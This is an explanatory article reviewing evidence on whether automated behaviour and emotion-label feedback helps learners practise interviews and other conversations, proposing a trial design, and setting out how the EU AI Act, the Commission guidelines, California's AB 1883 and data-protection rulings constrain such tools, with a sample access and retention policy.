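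Engineers call this abstention. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes systems that pass an uncertain case to a human expert or a stronger model, or collect more data. A practice tool could ask a coach to watch the clip, or ask the learner to record the answer again with a lamp in front of her. A stronger model helps only if the uncertainty comes from the first model's limits, not if listeners themselves disagree about the emotion.

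The screen has to distinguish "we found no anger" from "we didn't judge this part". Otherwise learners will take an empty page as praise. The distinction matters especially for beginners, who the coaches said are convinced that audiences think badly of them. A false warning confirms that belief, but false reassurance can also do harm. One coach worried that learners would arrive with flattering results from VocaCoach, the other tool in the workshops, and distrust her advice.

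Abstention can also be unfair. If the camera fails more often on dark skin, or the recogniser on some accents, those learners will get less complete reports for the same price. Developers should therefore publish the share of each group's clips on which the tool abstains, alongside its error rates, because a tool's false positive rates can look equal across groups only because it abstains more often on the people it reads worst.

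## Testing whether the feedback helps or harms

Accurate estimates and careful wording don't guarantee that a learner improves. Testing this requires comparing learners who got the feedback with similar learners who practised just as much without it, because most people get better with practice alone. People who don't know which learners got the feedback should judge the results. If the software also marks the final performance, a learner can raise her score by finding out what it responds to, while an interviewer might notice no change.

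### Feedback on behaviour

The strongest result in favour of automatic feedback comes from *MACH* (Hoque, Courgeon and colleagues, 2013), an MIT study of a job-interview coach that runs on a laptop. A 3D character asks questions and nods at the answers. Afterwards, the program shows the learner her own video with graphs of her smiles, head movements, pauses, pace, volume, pitch and filler words, but it doesn't name her emotions.

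The researchers recruited 90 job-seeking undergraduates, gave each a mock interview with a career counsellor, and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group watched commercial videos about interview technique. The second practised with the character and watched their own recordings. The third did the same and also saw the graphs. A week after the first interview, every student had a second one with the same counsellor and new questions. Two other counsellors rated the interview videos without knowing which group a student was in or which interview came first.

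Students who had seen the graphs improved on several ratings, including overall performance and how much the counsellor would like to work with them. The other two groups' ratings did not change. One of those groups had the same rehearsal and the same chance to watch themselves, but saw no graphs, so the graphs are the most likely cause of the improvement.

The study was small, with about 30 students in each group, and covered one practice session and one week. The judges came from the university's careers service, and the developers had modelled the character on four MIT counsellors, so students may have learned what MIT counsellors like, which may differ from what employers want.

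Medical schools have tested EQClinic, the video-call system that graphs a student's smiling, nodding and speaking time. *Improving Medical Students' Awareness of Their Non-Verbal Communication* reports a pilot in which 18 students each interviewed an actor playing a patient, and 13 completed the final survey. Before the interview, 3 of 18 named a non-verbal skill they wanted to work on. After seeing the feedback, 7 of 13 did. On a seven-point scale, agreement that non-verbal behaviour matters rose from 5.9 to 6.2, and agreement that words are the main factor fell from 4.1 to 3.6.

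This pilot had no comparison group and measured opinions instead of skill. The students came to agree more with the belief the tool is built on, which isn't obviously progress for someone learning to take a medical history. Some of the feedback was also wrong, and could have led a student to decide to break a habit she didn't have. A human checker found that 86% of the face-touching gestures the software reported had not happened.

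Another pilot, reported in *EQClinic*, found no improvement in students' overall scores between two consultations, but the students' ratings of themselves moved closer to the ratings their tutors and the actors gave them. Some of this change may come from familiarity with the form. If students did become better at judging their own performance, that would be useful, because they would need the tool less.

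The largest test was a randomised trial reported in *A Web-Based Telehealth Training Platform Incorporating Automated Nonverbal Behavior Feedback* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2016). It assigned 268 second-year medical students to use EQClinic either early in the semester or later. Between those periods, tutors who didn't know which group each student was in watched the students interview an actor in person and scored them from 4 to 16.

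| Students at the first assessment | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Had not yet used EQClinic | 107 | 12.58 |
| Had used EQClinic | 59 | 13.02 |
| Had used it and looked at the behaviour graphs | 33 | 13.21 |
| Had used it and not looked at the graphs | 26 | 12.77 |

The difference between students who had used EQClinic and those who hadn't was 0.44 points, or just over a quarter of a standard deviation, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Liu and colleagues emphasise that students who had looked at the graphs scored significantly higher than those who hadn't used the system (p = 0.04). But the graph viewers had chosen to return a day later to study graphs of their own nodding, so they were probably already keener than average. They also did not score significantly higher than the EQClinic users who had skipped the graphs.

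Another problem is that only 44% of the first group took the first assessment, compared with 79% of the second, so the two sets of scores no longer come from randomly chosen students.

The same weakness affects the paper's most impressive result, a rise in the second group's average from 12.58 to 13.53 after students used EQClinic (p = 0.005). The paper describes this as a comparison of the same students before and after. But 12.58 is the average of all 107 students who took the first assessment, and 13.53 is the average of the 30 who also used EQClinic and returned for the second. The published test statistic fits a comparison between these two sets of students. If stronger students were more likely to return, the average would have risen even if no one had improved.

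Even a clear difference would not have shown that the graphs helped, because students who used EQClinic also got an extra practice consultation, a recording of it, and ratings and comments from the actor. The MIT study could separate the effect of the graphs from that of the practice because one group had practice and video only.

### Feedback that names emotions

*Communication skills training exploiting multimodal emotion recognition* (2016) tested FILTWAM, software that estimates emotion from a webcam and a microphone inside a training game. The players were 25 employees of a Dutch research institute. In each task, they watched a short clip, such as one of a manager refusing them a promotion, and then spoke a given sentence with a prescribed emotion. They did the same 28 tasks in three rounds. In half of the blocks of tasks, the software gave feedback on whether they had expressed the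 right emotion, and in the other half it gave none.

The table shows how often the software accepted the emotion in their voices.

| Voice tasks | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 45% | 51% | 58% |
| With feedback | 50% | 60% | 67% |

Players improved by 17 points in the blocks with feedback and by 13 points in the blocks without it, so most of the gain came with practice alone. The advantage of feedback was statistically significant for voices but not for faces, and it disappeared for both when the researchers accounted for possible differences in difficulty between blocks. Every block with feedback also followed one without it, so players had already warmed up. But players could have carried what they learned from the feedback into the blocks without it, which would hide some of the benefit.

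The more serious objection is that FILTWAM itself measured the results. When two human raters checked the recordings, the software was right about 70% of the faces and 61.5% of the voices, so players who adjusted to its feedback were also learning its mistakes. The study doesn't show whether other people would have found the players easier to understand by the end.

Pereira and Hone (2021), in *Communication Skills Training Intervention Based on Automated Recognition of Nonverbal Signals*, used human judges. They trained 22 university staff and students to give media interviews, matched them in pairs by sex, native language and first rating, and tossed a coin to decide which of each pair would get extra feedback. Everybody had a lecture, three practice interviews with a journalist, a replay of each interview and the journalist's comments. Those given extra feedback also saw charts from face-analysis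 software, voice-analysis software, a wrist sensor and a badge worn round the neck. The charts showed both behaviour, such as smiles and posture, and emotion labels, such as "contempt" and "upset", and marked a range that counted as good performance.

Three observers who did not know the groups then rated the interviews from 1 to 7.

| Group | Before training | After training, same day | Six months later |
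|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist's comments and charts | 4.44 | 5.30 | 6.46 |
| Journalist's comments only | 4.18 | 4.79 | 5.33 |

Both groups improved on the day, and the difference between their gains was not significant (p = 0.32). This is weak evidence that the charts did nothing, because a trial with 11 people in each group can reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation, which would be a very large effect for five extra minutes of feedback.

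Six months later, the difference was larger and on the borderline of significance (p = 0.05). The follow-up is too weak to support Pereira and Hone's conclusion that this sort of feedback is effective. Six of the 22 learners did not take part. A different journalist did the interviewing and different observers did the rating, so nobody can say how much either group had changed since the training. The feedback group had scored higher even before the training. Scores in the other group varied widely, so one or two bad interviews could account for much of the gap.

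The charts may have taught learners something they kept practising for six months, but it is at least as likely that the coin toss and the dropouts left slightly better speakers in one group.

Some of the labels on the charts were probably poor. The paper cites tests in which the voice company's analysis had an AUC between 0.53 and 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than chance, although it is unclear which of the company's products were tested. The voice chart included a bar for contentment, but the software scored contentment as zero so often that the researchers left it out of their own analysis.

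The learners still liked the charts. The feedback group rated the improvement in their confidence at 4.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.4 for the other group, and the gap for skill was about as large. Learners know what feedback they are getting, and a bank of sensors is impressive, so the satisfaction scores that vendors like to quote are weak evidence of whether a tool works.

The newest of these studies, *Speech- and Text-Based Emotion Recognition in Anesthesiology Residents* (Gershov, Bentov and colleagues, 2026), shows why emotion labels remain tempting. It analysed 164 simulated emergencies in which 90 trainee anaesthetists from 17 Israeli hospitals treated a mannequin. Software assigned one of eight emotions to each utterance, and a senior anaesthetist scored each performance from 1 to 5. During the worst phase of the emergency, fear and surprise made up 64% of the labels in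 poor performances. In excellent performances, almost all the speech was labelled neutral or calm while the trainee carried out the resuscitation protocol.

Nobody in this study received feedback on emotion, so it can't show that such feedback would help. A trainee who doesn't know what to do next has good reason to sound frightened, and teaching her to sound calm wouldn't teach her what to do. The senior anaesthetist who scored the trainees could also hear them, so a steady voice may have raised some scores. Over whole simulations, excellent and poor performances differed by only three or four percentage points for any one emotion. The words alone were a weaker guide than the voice, with no significant overall link to performance. Gershov and colleagues suggest using emotion labels alongside a debriefing, and they want larger studies before anyone uses them to assess competence.

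| Study | What learners were shown | Who judged the result | Did the comparison group practise as much? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoque and colleagues | Behaviour | Counsellors who didn't know the groups | Yes | Only learners who got feedback improved |
| Liu and colleagues | Behaviour, with an actor's comments | Tutors who didn't know the groups | No | Small difference, not significant |
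| *Communication skills training exploiting multimodal emotion recognition* | Emotion labels | The software | Yes | No clear advantage once task difficulty was allowed for |
| Pereira and Hone | Behaviour and emotion labels, with a journalist's comments | Observers who didn't know the groups | Yes | No significant difference on the day, borderline after six months |

The only study that used emotion labels alone had no human judge of the final result, and the only one that tested labels with human judges combined them with feedback on behaviour. Together, these studies give some support to feedback on behaviour and none to the idea that naming a learner's emotion makes her come across better. The AI empathy coach described earlier, which improved how people responded to someone else's feelings, also focused on what they said and did.

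### What being told an emotion does to a person

People tend to believe emotion labels, as the skin-sensor experiment described earlier showed, so a label can affect a learner even if she learns nothing from it. In a survey for the same paper, *On Being Told How We Feel*, many of the 188 respondents expected automatic trackers to measure their emotions objectively.

People can trust a system in this way even if it doesn't work. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked 12 people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. The instructions said that a dial on the screen showed an algorithm's assessment of how positive or negative the writing was. In fact the dial moved at random, with a slight drift in one direction, whenever somebody typed a word of more than four letters.

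The participants gave the dial's accuracy a median rating of 5 out of 7. Several tested it by typing cheerful words and watching the dial, and still believed in it. Others made excuses for it, and one wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with." Three wrote as if the dial had detected feelings that their words didn't show, which is disturbing because its reading was random.

The sample was very small, with only twelve people, four of whom were the researchers' own contacts who had tried early versions, and nobody used a working dial for comparison. But the result is consistent with the behavior of the office workers described earlier, who trusted face-analysis software that seldom matched their diaries. A developer can easily run the same check by giving some testers their real results and others a stranger's. If both groups find the feedback equally accurate, testers' approval is no evidence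 that the tool works.

Emotion labels may also change what learners feel. Springer and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which false feedback about stress affected how stressful people found a difficult task. Suppose Joan reads that she sounded anxious in her first answer. She may be more nervous during her second than if she had read nothing. A developer can test this by showing the message to a random half of learners before their second answer and having people rate that answer for both groups.

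Explaining how a system works doesn't reliably help people trust it the right amount. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) found that explanations of a mood-estimating system helped users who had no idea how it worked, but users with their own theory focused on the flaws and lost confidence. A page headed "how we calculate your score" may therefore lead one learner to trust a wrong label more and another to distrust a correct one.

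There is also evidence against the more alarming predictions. Hollis's (2018) dissertation, *On Being 'Fitter, Happier, and More Productive'*, tested whether emotion trackers harm people by pushing them to feel better, as some earlier psychological research suggested they might. In the first of two experiments, people took an exam while using an automatic stress tracker. They were told that its purpose was to reduce stress, to reduce stress with the help of a relaxation technique, or to help them learn about themselves, or they were given no purpose. In the second, people recorded their moods in a web app for 21 days. The app encouraged some to be more positive and others to know themselves better, while a third group only filled in surveys before and after.

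Well-being did not differ significantly between the groups in either experiment, so a tool that encourages people to improve their emotions doesn't necessarily make them feel worse. Neither experiment quite matches a practice tool, though. Everyone in the exam used the stress tracker, so that experiment can't show the effect of tracking itself. In the 21-day experiment, people entered their own moods rather than being told what they felt.

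In both experiments, people who were told that the trackers were for self-knowledge felt more successful and were more engaged. A practice tool could apply this by promising to show Joan how she comes across, instead of setting her the goal of sounding warmer.

Hollis also cites research showing that feedback can backfire when it evaluates the person, and that people who have fallen short of a standard may avoid information about themselves. "Empathy: 41%" evaluates the person, much more than "you started talking twice while she was still speaking" does. If low scorers stop opening the tool, the average score of the remaining users will rise, and the company may take this as proof that its training works.

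### Masking and performing for the software

Masking means hiding an emotion or putting on a different one. People already do it in front of important strangers, as Friesen's Japanese students did when the experimenter was in the room. A tool that scores faces and voices gives them another reason to mask, and a learner may start to perform for the software instead of the person she is preparing to meet.

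The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Two of the people with the random dial changed their writing to see how the dial would respond. Players of the Dutch game could aim only for the software's rating, since nothing else determined whether they had sounded sad. In the media-interview study, the face-analysis software recorded a larger fall in frowning among learners who had seen the charts, but the observers did not rate their interviews as significantly more improved.

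Part of the feedback group's larger fall in frowning may be a return to normal, because that group frowned more than the other at the start and about the same amount at the end. The researchers also treated every ten seconds of video as a separate case, which gave them 646 cases from 22 people and made small differences look far more certain than they were. Still, the example shows that a learner's score can change without her audience noticing.

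*From Regulation to Support* (2025) raises a different objection, about tools that help people manage their emotions in care settings. Such tools can impose a standard of proper expression and flag reactions that are appropriate to a person's situation. The paper argues that children, older people and people with health conditions are most at risk, because they often have less power to disagree. It offers an argument rather than measurements, but the same thing could happen in training. If a hospice nurse practises telling a family that their father has died, and the tool marks her down for sadness, she may learn to look unmoved, which many families would take badly.

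Masking could be harmful even when it works. A call-centre worker who learns to keep a cheerful voice through complaints may please the callers and go home exhausted, and her recordings would still get good ratings. The only way to find out about the exhaustion is to ask her. *I Spent 14 Hours Debugging Just One Assignment* (Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) describes EmotionStream, a tool that combines emotion estimates from two face-analysis programs with people's own reports. A practice tool could likewise ask learners after each session whether they had hidden or exaggerated anything because the software was watching, and how tiring the session was.

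A mismatch between the tool's emotion label and the learner's own report isn't enough to show that she is masking her feelings, because facial expressions often don't match feelings even when nobody is hiding anything. A better test is to record some of her answers with the scoring on and others with it off, in random order, telling her each time whether it is on. If people who don't know when the scoring was on find her more natural with it off, the tool is changing the behaviour it is meant to describe.

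### A trial that would settle the main question

A buyer needs to know whether naming a learner's emotion helps her more than describing her behaviour, and how both compare with a human coach. The design below uses people preparing for hospital job interviews, as Joan is. With a different panel of judges, it would work equally well for sales calls or difficult conversations.

The trial should recruit 450 learners and assign 150 to each of three arms. The difference between the EQClinic groups was a little under 0.3 standard deviations, so the trial should be able to detect a difference of that size. An 80% chance of doing so takes about 175 learners per arm, or about 110 if the analysis adjusts for each learner's first interview and first and later ratings correlate at 0.6. Recruiting 150 per arm allows for around a quarter of learners probably dropping out.

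Every participant has a recorded first interview with a human interviewer before being assigned to an arm. The researchers then randomise separately within each group that the bias audit covers, such as speakers of a particular dialect, so that every arm gets the same mix of groups.

All learners do the same three practice sessions, with the same questions, replay of their recordings and review time. Only the comments differ, and nobody gets more than three per session.

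| Arm | Example of a comment | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour feedback | "You spoke 30% faster here than in the rest of your answer." | The software |
| Emotion labels | "You sounded anxious here." | The same software, about the same moment |
| Human coach | Whatever the coach thinks most useful | A coach who has watched the recording |

The two software arms have to comment on the same moments. Otherwise, a difference between them might come from one program choosing better moments rather than from naming the emotion.

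Each learner has a second interview within a week of the last practice session and a third interview six months later. The interviewers ask new questions each time and don't know which arm of the trial the learner was in.

Ten people who sit on hospital appointment panels judge each recording by answering one main question, fixed in advance, such as how willing they would be to appoint this person. The researchers should wait until they have all the six-month recordings and then shuffle the three interviews together, so that the judges don't know which came first and the same panel rates all of them. Pereira and Hone's follow-up didn't do this, which makes its result hard to interpret. Ten ratings of each of the 1,350 five-minute recordings would take 1,125 hours of viewing. Two-minute excerpts would cut this to 450 hours.

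**Harms.** Learners fill in a short anxiety questionnaire before each interview and report any masking after each practice session. The judges also rate how natural the learner seemed. For a sample of the flagged moments, the panel says whether it heard the emotion the software named, and the learner says whether she believed the label. The most important measure is how often learners believed a label that the panel rejected.

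The trial's results should include the average benefit, the false labels and the change in anxiety for each group of learners separately. These estimates will be rough. Detecting a difference in benefit between two halves of the learners takes about four times as many people as detecting the average benefit. If 50 people from a group remained in each arm, the estimate for that group would have a margin of about 0.3 standard deviations, precise enough to detect serious harm but not a small disadvantage.

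The main analysis counts every learner in her assigned arm, including those who stopped reading their feedback. The researchers should try to record later interviews even with learners who gave up the practice. Comparing only the keen learners made EQClinic look better than its main result.

If learners in all three arms improve equally, the trial won't show whether each kind of feedback worked or practice alone caused the improvement. Adding a fourth arm of 150 learners who get only practice and replay would answer that. It would cost much less than the coaching arm, which needs about 225 hours of a coach's time at half an hour per session. A company that can't afford coaches can run the other arms on its own new users, since they differ only in what appears on the screen.

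The researchers should write down beforehand what they will do with each result. If the panel rates learners from the emotion-label arm higher, and those learners' anxiety and false labels are no worse in any group, the labels are worth keeping. If the panel can't tell the two software arms apart, the developer should drop the labels, because they bring false warnings that plain descriptions avoid. If the software's own scores rise in the emotion-label arm while the panel's ratings stay flat, the learners have been practising to score well with the software.

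## Checking what the law allows and who may see the results

Even a tool that passes such a trial may be illegal for an employer to use. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers the companies that sell such systems and the organisations that use them, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Recital 44, part of the Act's preamble, justifies the ban by the scientific doubts about inferring emotion from expressions and by the weak position of employees and students, who can't easily refuse.

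The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the AI Act's ban using examples similar to practice tools. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but regulators will probably start from them. A buyer can use them to answer four questions about a tool.

### Does the tool use biometric data?

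The ban applies only to emotions inferred from biometric data. The Act defines this as personal data that software extracts from someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, so faces, voices, gestures and even typing rhythm count. The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, has a narrower definition, under which the data must be able to identify a unique person. The European Commission applies the broader definition here, so a webcam tool can fall under the ban even if it can't identify the learner. The Future of Privacy Forum objects in *Red Lines under EU AI Act* that the Act's Recital 14 ties the term to the GDPR. Under the GDPR's definition, systems that can't identify anyone would fall outside the ban.

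Written text isn't biometric data. The guidelines give the example of software that estimates the tone of an article. They don't discuss transcripts that a computer makes from somebody's voice. The ban probably doesn't cover a tool that discards the sound and analyzes only Joan's words. It probably covers a multimodal language model that receives the recording, even if the model relies mostly on the words, and a tool that infers nervousness from the length of her pauses.

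An employer can therefore avoid the ban by switching from voice to text, although text classifiers can mistake a dialect for anger. Employment and education are both on the Act's list of high-risk areas, so a text tool that grades staff or students may still have to meet the high-risk requirements. Data protection law applies to it either way.

### Does it infer an emotion or only report behaviour?

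A tool performs emotion recognition if it concludes that a person was happy or angry, but not if it only reports that she smiled, frowned or raised her voice. For example, the European Commission says a broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. The ban therefore doesn't cover feedback such as "you spoke 30% faster here", but it does cover "you were anxious" if the tool inferred this from the voice. Pain and fatigue count as physical states, not emotions, so the ban doesn't cover a system that detects that a pilot is tired.

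It is less clear whether the ban covers impression labels. Until a court rules on this, a buyer should assume that it covers those taken from the face or voice. The guidelines warn against avoiding the ban by calling an emotion an attitude, and they apply it to a system that finds someone "is showing for example an angry attitude", which is very close to "You came across as angry". A supplier could still argue that "four in ten interviewers would hear anxiety" is a claim about interviewers and infers nothing about the learner. Retorio's statement that it does not deduce inner emotional states suggests a similar argument. Scores with names such as "engagement" also risk being banned, because the guidelines treat inferring students' interest and attention as prohibited.

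How a school describes a measurement can therefore matter as much as the measurement. In November 2026 a dispute arose over Nanjing University's count of raised heads, which measured posture, not emotion. The ban would not cover an EU university that only counted raised heads, or one that tracked students' eyes during an online exam to catch cheating. It would probably apply if a university presented the count of raised heads as a measure of interest. That inference would also be poor, since students look down to take notes.

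Some products have emotion recognition as a side feature, such as a meeting transcriber that also labels moods. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers them. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that the ban may apply to sellers just because their technology can infer emotions. A supplier should therefore remove emotion labels from the versions it sells to employers and schools, not just hide them from the screen.

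### Does an employer or an educational institution use it?

In its guidelines, the European Commission reads "workplace" broadly, to include virtual spaces and to cover contractors, trainees, volunteers and job candidates as well as employees. "Education institutions" include public and private ones at every level, online or in person, and vocational and continuing training. A common sign of one is that it is accredited or awards certificates. It is unclear whether a commercial school of public speaking counts, because the Commission adds "training institutions" to the Act's wording without explaining which ones it means.

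Joan bought her practice tool herself and uses it on her own laptop, so the ban does not apply, even though she is preparing for a job. If the hospital gave the same tool to its applicants, it would be using emotion recognition in recruitment, which is prohibited. The guidelines make the same distinction for a language app that recognises emotions. People may use it privately, but a school may not require its students to use it. A university careers service that offers a practice tool to anyone who wants it falls between those two examples, and would be safest meeting the conditions for training described below.

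### Can the result reach an assessor?

The guidelines give two examples in which emotion recognition is allowed for training in a workplace or school. The table lists them alongside similar uses that the guidelines do not allow.

| Use | Allowed? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger by webcam and voice | No | |
| The call centre uses the same system only for personal training | Yes | Human resources staff don't get the results, which can't affect assessment, promotion or anything else in the work relationship |
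| A school infers students' interest and attention | No | |
| A school uses emotion recognition in role-play, for example to train actors or teachers | Yes | The results can't affect the person's evaluation or certification |
| An employer uses emotion recognition during recruitment or probation | No | |

The weakness of this permission is that it isn't in the Act. Article 5(1)(f) makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but not for training. The Commission can argue that the ban exists because employers and schools have power over people, and that a learner has less to fear if only she sees her results. But lawmakers chose two exceptions, which the Commission itself says should be read narrowly, so it is odd to add another through an example. An employee whose manager tells her to use the tool also can't freely refuse to have her face analysed, whoever sees the result.

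The wording of the law seems to favour the case against allowing emotion labels in staff training. A supplier that sells them for that use in the EU is therefore taking a legal risk, and the trials so far give it little reason to do so. Feedback on behaviour avoids this problem and has better evidence behind it.

The medical and safety exceptions will seldom help a practice tool. According to the European Commission, therapeutic use means use of a certified medical device, and safety means protecting life and health. Helping an autistic employee or student can qualify, but general stress monitoring can't. A hospital that wanted to grade trainee anaesthetists on how frightened they sounded might argue that it was protecting patients. It would have to show that no less intrusive method would work, even though a senior anaesthetist can already watch the simulation.

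If an organisation relies on the training examples, the word "can't" in the table sets a high standard. Keeping results from the human resources department isn't enough if a line manager who decides on promotions can open them. A course certificate that requires a minimum warmth score shows that the learner reached that score.

Averages can also reveal one person's score. Suppose a manager sees that a team of five averages 6.0 out of 10, and that the average becomes 6.2 when Joan leaves. The team's total was 30 and the remaining four total 24.8, so if nobody else's score changed, Joan's was 5.2.

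EU countries and collective agreements may also set stricter rules to protect workers. A company that meets the guidelines still has to check national law and consult its employees' representatives where the law requires it.

### Duties on tools outside the ban

Emotion recognition that the Act doesn't ban is high-risk. Its makers and users will have to manage risks, check the quality of data, keep records and arrange human oversight. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to December 2, 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists two new bans on sexual imagery and no change to the emotion ban.

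A system already on the market before December 2, 2027 doesn't have to meet the new duties as long as its design doesn't change significantly. That exemption may not last long for practice tools, because their makers often replace the models inside them. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. This deadline could matter to a public hospital.

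The same amendments make bias audits easier, though the law doesn't require them. Developers and the organisations that use their systems may now process sensitive data, such as data on race or health, to detect and correct bias. They may do this only when it is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymous data wouldn't work, and they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. A developer who repeats the audit after every change of component will therefore probably have to collect the data again.

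Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(3) of the EU AI Act has required organisations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the July changes did not postpone this duty, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the notice has to come no later than the first exposure. A learner using a practice tool therefore has to be told before it records their neutral face, and in a group exercise everybody on camera has to be told.

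Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* points out that telling people about a prohibited use doesn't make it lawful. An employer can't get round the ban with a consent box. The Commission plans to review its 2025 guidelines regularly, so a buyer should check the current examples before signing a contract.

### Budapest Bank, Microsoft and HireVue

European regulators acted against emotion recognition at work before the AI Act existed. Budapest Bank used AI to analyse recordings of customer-service calls, including the emotions of callers and employees. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined the bank 250 million forints, well over half a million euros, for breaking the GDPR and ordered it to stop analysing emotions in the calls.

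According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, not as biometric data that needs special protection. So the GDPR can stop emotion analysis even where the data doesn't meet the narrower definition of biometric data. The authority also held that the bank should have weighed its employees' interests separately from its customers', because employees are subordinate to it. A company that coaches its salespeople on recordings of real calls has the same two groups to consider. The AI Act's ban protects the salespeople but not the customers, while the GDPR protects both.

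In June 2022 Microsoft announced that its Face service would stop estimating emotions, along with attributes such as age and gender. No regulator had ordered the change, which Microsoft made for commercial reasons and on principle. It cited the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are, the difficulty of applying such estimates across regions and groups of people, and privacy. Microsoft closed these features to new customers at once and gave existing customers, including the makers of any coaching tool built on the emotion labels, until June 30, 2023, to replace them.

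HireVue, which sells video-interview software to employers, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces in its assessments. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had filed a complaint about the company with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019. HireVue said it had found in its own research that facial analysis no longer added much to what it could learn from candidates' words. The change removed the most disputed signal, but HireVue continued to analyse candidates' answers automatically.

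### Rules in the United States and Britain

California has gone further than the EU in some respects. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The law bars employers from using workplace surveillance tools with AI to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state (text in CalMatters, *AB 1883*, 2026). In *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026), DLA Piper lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson single out the reference to emotion as setting it apart from other states' surveillance laws.

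| | EU AI Act | California's AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Signals covered | Face, voice and other biometric data | Any data a tool collects about employees, apparently including text |
| Employees | Covered | Covered |
| Job candidates | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Students | Covered | Not covered |
| Exception for training | In the guidelines only | None |
| Highest penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | $500 for each violation |

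The California law defines a surveillance tool as almost anything that collects employees' communications, behaviour or biometrics without a person watching directly. A coaching tool that an employer provides would probably count as one, so an employer can't rely on switching to transcripts, or on keeping the results from human resources, to comply. The law restricts only employers, so it doesn't affect an employee who buys her own tool.

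Lawyers disagree about the safety clause. Tobey and colleagues read it as an exception that allows emotion recognition when the purpose is safety. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *California passes AB 1883 targeting AI workplace surveillance of employees* (2026), reads it as allowing safety tools only if they don't recognise emotions. The firm also warns that small penalties could add up if courts count every use. At $500 per use, putting 200 people through ten practice sessions each could cost an employer $1 million.

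Other US rules are narrower. HRKatha, a human resources news site, mentions Illinois's limits on AI analysis of video interviews and Maryland's on facial recognition. The Illinois law requires employers to tell applicants that AI will analyse the video, explain how it works and get their consent. If an applicant asks, the employer must delete the video within 30 days and tell anyone who holds a copy to do the same. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations in October 2022 against relying on emotion analysis, which it considered immature and liable to discriminate.

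### A short access and retention policy

A learner won't practise honestly if she thinks her worst attempt may reach the person who decides her promotion. The policy below meets the conditions in the Commission's training examples and is strict enough for most other places. The time periods in it are suggestions, except where the law sets them.

| Data | Who may see it | When the tool deletes it |
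|---|---|---|
| Recording and transcript | The learner, and a coach she chooses for that recording | After 30 days, unless she decides to keep it |
| Emotion estimates, where lawful | The learner only | With the recording |
| Her usual pitch, pace and number of flags | The learner only | When she closes her account, or after a year without use |
| Whether she finished the course | The training administrator | When the employer's course records expire |
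| Averages of behaviour measures, never emotions | The training administrator, for groups of 20 or more | After a year |
| Volunteers' recordings for a bias audit | Named testers | When the developer has corrected the bias |

Some rules don't fit in a table:

- The account belongs to the learner, and the employer's administrators can't open it, export from it or reset its password. She can take her data with her when she leaves.
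- A manager may not ask a learner to share her results, because few employees would feel able to refuse. A coach who sees them may not report on her or take part in assessing her.
- Course completion depends on doing the exercises and never on reaching a score.
- The supplier doesn't train its models on her recordings unless she agrees separately, and she gets the same feedback if she declines.
- When she deletes a recording, the supplier also deletes the copies held by its subcontractors, including any company whose language model processed it.

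Before launch, someone from the employer's human resources department should log in with every permission the employer has and try to find out how one named learner did. The supplier should try the same with its support staff's accounts, since people at the supplier can leak a result as easily as a manager can.
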